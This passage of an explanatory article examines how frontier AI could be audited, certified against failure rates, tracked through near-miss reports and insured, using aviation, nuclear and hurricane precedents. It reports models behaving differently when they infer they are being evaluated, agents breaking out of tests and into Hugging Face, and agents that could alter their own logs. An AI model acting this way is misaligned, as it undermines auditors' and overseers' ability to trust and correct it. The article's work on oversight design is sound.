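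Financial auditors face this danger too, and American law requires the partner in charge of a public company's audit to step aside after five years. AI companies could rotate their evaluators similarly, but there may not be enough of them. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team.

Amodei would also let Anthropic remove sensitive or proprietary material from evaluators' reports, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, expects these decisions to be political and commercial. An outside body could make them instead, as IBBIS does for the data on redesigned toxins.

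Models may also behave differently for auditors. In August the AI research organisation Transluce reported that frontier models changed their behaviour depending on who they inferred was talking to them. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer AI company employees more cautiously. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had identified the person, but that of newer models no longer does.

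In the early 1960s, an American company borrowed money against tanks of salad oil that mostly contained water, and pumped the real oil from tank to tank ahead of the inspectors. The remedy was to visit unannounced and check all the tanks at once. AI auditors can likewise examine records of a model's ordinary work instead of relying on staged tests. This would help, but Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, warns that sampling past conversations does not reveal new problems before they happen.

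### Failure rates borrowed from aviation

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, argue that governments tell developers to keep risk acceptable without defining "acceptable" or explaining how to measure it. They propose that a public authority set the highest acceptable probability of failure and specify the conditions in which the AI system will operate. A tester would then use samples to calculate an upper limit on the system's real failure rate. The system would pass if that limit was below the authority's figure.

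The model for this is aviation's limit of one critical failure in a billion hours. Levy and Perl demonstrate the idea on an automatic braking system. Their method makes many slightly altered copies of an input, such as a photograph of a road. For each copy, it records how confident the system is in its most likely wrong answer. It then fits a bell curve to these scores and calculates how much of the curve lies where the system would make a mistake.

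The estimates were within 1% of the exact answer on networks small enough for researchers to calculate it. They took less than 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. The tester also doesn't need access to the model's internals, which companies may be unwilling to give.

The bell curve saves an enormous amount of testing. Suppose a tester runs *n* independent trials and sees no failures. If the real failure rate were 3/*n*, the chance of such a clean result would be

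(1 − 3/*n*)ⁿ ≈ e⁻³ ≈ 5%,

so the tester can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 3/*n*. To show in this way that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, it would have to run for 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

A tester can use a bell curve to estimate how often very rare failures occur from a much smaller sample, but only if the curve still fits the scores at the extreme end, where there may be no observations. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the scores do not always follow a bell curve, for example when a language model reads text with typos.

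Aircraft makers follow a standard called DO-178, which governs how engineers specify, write and check a program. They do not test software for billions of hours to prove their figure either. Levy and Perl note that investigators have never blamed a commercial crash on a failure of software certified this way. That record is compatible with the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, because the problem was in the software's specification. The software responded to a faulty sensor by pushing the plane's nose down, as its designers had specified, so a certificate would have shown that it met its specification.

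For AI agents, the authority would have trouble even describing the operating conditions, because an agent with internet access can encounter almost anything. The method also treats failures as random accidents and excludes deliberate attacks. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were searching for weaknesses, so their success was not like a random error in a photograph. Even a tiny failure rate may be unacceptable if a company runs enough agents. At one failure per million tasks, agents that do 10 million tasks a day would fail ten times a day.

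Auditors could still use these statistics to measure how well a control handles known attacks. If a filter blocks all 3,000 randomly chosen examples of a known attack, an auditor can report with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one in 1,000 attacks of that kind. The result would not apply to attacks nobody has thought of, but others could check it.

### Near misses and test environments

Companies can start recording near misses without an agreed failure rate. At the start of every audit, August asks the client for records of AI systems behaving in unintended ways, including problems that staff caught before they caused harm. Most clients, like the university with the intrusive chatbot, have no such records.

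Aviation shows how useful such records can be. In 1974 a United Airlines crew misunderstood an instruction about when to descend and narrowly missed a mountain near Washington. Six weeks later, in December, a TWA crew made the same mistake and their airliner hit the same mountain, killing all 92 people on board. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA. In 1976 the US government set up a confidential reporting system, run by the space agency NASA, so that airlines could learn from each other's close calls.

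AI developers are in a similar position, since OpenAI and Anthropic both found that their agents had broken out of tests. Zhang and colleagues note that incident reports can be due within two days under the European code, but legally required reports leave out many such events.

August wants the law to require audits of test environments, registration of frontier models before deployment and incident reports with fixed deadlines. An auditor could check whether agents in a test environment can reach the internet, which passwords they can access and whether they can alter their own logs. August stresses that none of this requires a company to slow down. That makes the proposal easier to accept, though a company might still have to delay a test if an auditor found a flaw in its barriers.

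There could be too many reports to review one by one. According to August, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly investigating tens of thousands of incidents by late September. One person reviewing ten a day would need eight years to get through 20,000. Financial auditors handle millions of transactions by concentrating on large ones and sampling the rest. A developer could similarly log everything, send serious cases to a regulator and let an auditor sample the rest. If the auditor checked 300 random entries and found no serious cases that the developer had missed, such cases would probably make up less than 1% of the log.

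People must also feel safe to report. NASA removes names from the reports it receives, and aviation regulators usually waive the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes. AI developers have no such arrangement. Similar protection for AI companies should probably exclude repeated failures, or a company could keep reporting the same weakness in its safeguards without fixing it.

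### How insurance controls risk

In 1835 Zachariah Allen, a mill owner in Rhode Island, asked his insurer for a lower premium because he had made his mill more resistant to fire. The insurer refused, so he and other mill owners founded a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. It inspected their mills and insured only well-protected ones. Insurers still charge less for safer buildings, require precautions as a condition of cover, and send inspectors.

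These methods depend on knowing roughly how often losses happen. Suppose that one mill in 1,000 burns down each year and each fire costs $5 million. The expected loss per mill is $5,000 a year. An insurer that covers 10,000 mills should expect about ten fires a year, costing $50 million. If it charges each mill $10,000 a year, it collects $100 million, enough to cover 20 fires. More than 20 fires will happen in only about one year in 600.

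The calculation works only if the fires are mostly independent. If a single cause could burn all 10,000 mills in the same year, the expected loss per mill might still be $5,000, but the insurer could owe $50 billion. AI losses might be linked because thousands of companies use the same few models, so one flaw could affect them all. An insurer of frontier developers would also have only a handful of customers, too few for good and bad years to balance out.

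### When regulation by insurance works

Insurance can also make people less careful, since somebody else will pay, which economists call moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance reduces harm when the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. Whether they do depends partly on how badly the company would have behaved without insurance.

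Trout thinks insurance can help most with catastrophes that injure people who are not the company's customers. Unlike customers, these people can't put pressure on the company by taking their business elsewhere. A company may also be "judgment-proof", or unable to pay for all the damage it might do. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected cost to society is $1 billion a year, but the owners can lose only their company, so their own expected loss is $50 million a year. They have little financial reason to spend more than that on prevention.

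If the law made this developer buy $200 billion of cover, a fair premium would be $200 million a year. The developer would then have a stronger reason to invest in safety, provided the insurer could recognise good precautions and reduce the premium for them. Otherwise, the developer would pay the same whether it was careful or not, and moral hazard would weaken its incentive to invest in safety.

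Trout finds several other reasons why frontier developers may take too little care, including a race for customers, overconfident founders and the possibility of a government bailout. Insurers will not fix these problems without government help, partly because ordinary policies tend to exclude catastrophes. Trout recommends requiring a few large developers to insure against catastrophic harm, preferably through one specialised mutual. A developer could not meet the requirement through a "captive", an insurer it owns and uses only to insure itself. Trout thinks a broad requirement to insure routine AI risks would be worse.

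Trout works for an AI insurer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, though it did not fund the research. The paper also reports critics' evidence that some insurers have set premiums too low in order to win customers, and that some have encouraged clients to tick boxes or hide information to avoid liability. A single mutual would avoid the first problem because it would not need to compete on price. It would help less with the second, because developers that owned their insurer might all prefer to keep damaging facts quiet.

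### The nuclear precedent

American nuclear insurance is close to what Trout proposes, and Congress designed it before any commercial reactor had caused a disaster. In 1957 a government study estimated that a severe accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of property damage. Private insurers had almost no loss data and would cover only $60 million per reactor. Electricity companies were unwilling to build reactors on those terms, so Congress passed the Price–Anderson Act. The Act added $500 million of government cover and capped total liability at the combined $560 million, less than a tenth of the estimated property damage.

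Congress later replaced most of the government's money with contributions from the industry. Each large reactor's operator must now buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all of the roughly 95 reactors must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, in instalments. Together these sources provide about $16 billion. The operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress has promised to consider what else to do.

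Because nuclear operators share the cost of an accident, each has a reason to care about the others' safety. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose experts inspect member plants. In his 1994 book on the institute, the political scientist Joseph Rees called the companies "hostages of each other." The main insurer of damage to the plants themselves, a mutual, considers the institute's ratings when it sets premiums.

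This supports Trout's view that compulsory, pooled insurance can encourage safety, but it is unclear how much insurance has done so, because a federal regulator also licenses every reactor and can shut one down. Insurers paid about $71 million over the Three Mile Island accident, and the operators have never had to make the extra contributions, so a large disaster has never tested the pool.

Price–Anderson's liability cap weakens the incentive. The Japanese government expects the 2011 Fukushima disaster to cost more than 20 trillion yen, well over $100 billion, including cleaning up and dismantling the plant. If an American accident cost that much, the operators would pay only a fraction. Price–Anderson comes close to promising a government rescue. In Trout's framework, the expectation of such a rescue is one of the distortions that insurance ought to correct.

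If six AI developers formed a pool like the nuclear one, they could raise $16 billion by contributing about $2.7 billion each. Each would bear about a sixth of the cost of another's accident, compared with about 1% per reactor in the nuclear pool, so they would have more reason to watch one another. But they would probably need outside inspectors, because they compete directly and guard their methods. American electricity companies mostly served separate regions when they founded their institute, so they could show each other their plants without losing customers.

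Nuclear accidents are also easier to insure against than AI accidents. A reactor stays in one place, and a meltdown in Pennsylvania does not cause another in California. An escaped AI agent could damage companies in many countries, and another developer's agents might have the same weakness.

### Pricing a loss that has never happened

Insurers can price catastrophic risks without a long record of losses by using a catastrophe model, which simulates thousands of possible events and estimates the damage from each. Trout answers the objection that nobody knows what to charge for insuring AI catastrophes with case studies of insurers that priced the risks of cyberattacks, pandemics, nuclear accidents and terrorism.

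Hurricane insurance shows why these models are useful. Before Hurricane Andrew struck Florida in 1992, many insurers set premiums from their own recent losses, which were low because few severe storms had hit the state in decades. Andrew cost insurers about $15 billion and bankrupted several. One modelling company had predicted losses on that scale by combining older weather records with the location and value of buildings. Insurers widely adopted such models after the hurricane.

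Catastrophe modellers knew how hurricanes work and had about a century of records. AI risk is more like terrorism, because the threat can adapt to the defences. After the attacks of September 2001, many insurers stopped covering terrorism, and modellers had to rely heavily on experts' guesses about targets and methods. In 2002 Congress passed a law under which the government shares the largest losses, and it has renewed the law several times. Insurers can therefore cover a risk they understand poorly, but it helps if someone else shares the largest losses.

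Even a roughly estimated premium might improve safety. If an insurer offers a 20% discount to developers whose agents cannot alter their own logs, a developer has a reason to protect its logs even if the basic premium is wrong by a factor of ten. The insurer only has to be right that the precaution reduces the risk, and near-miss records and audits of test environments could help it check this. After a catastrophe, however, an insurer that had charged a tenth of the right premium might not have enough money to pay the victims.
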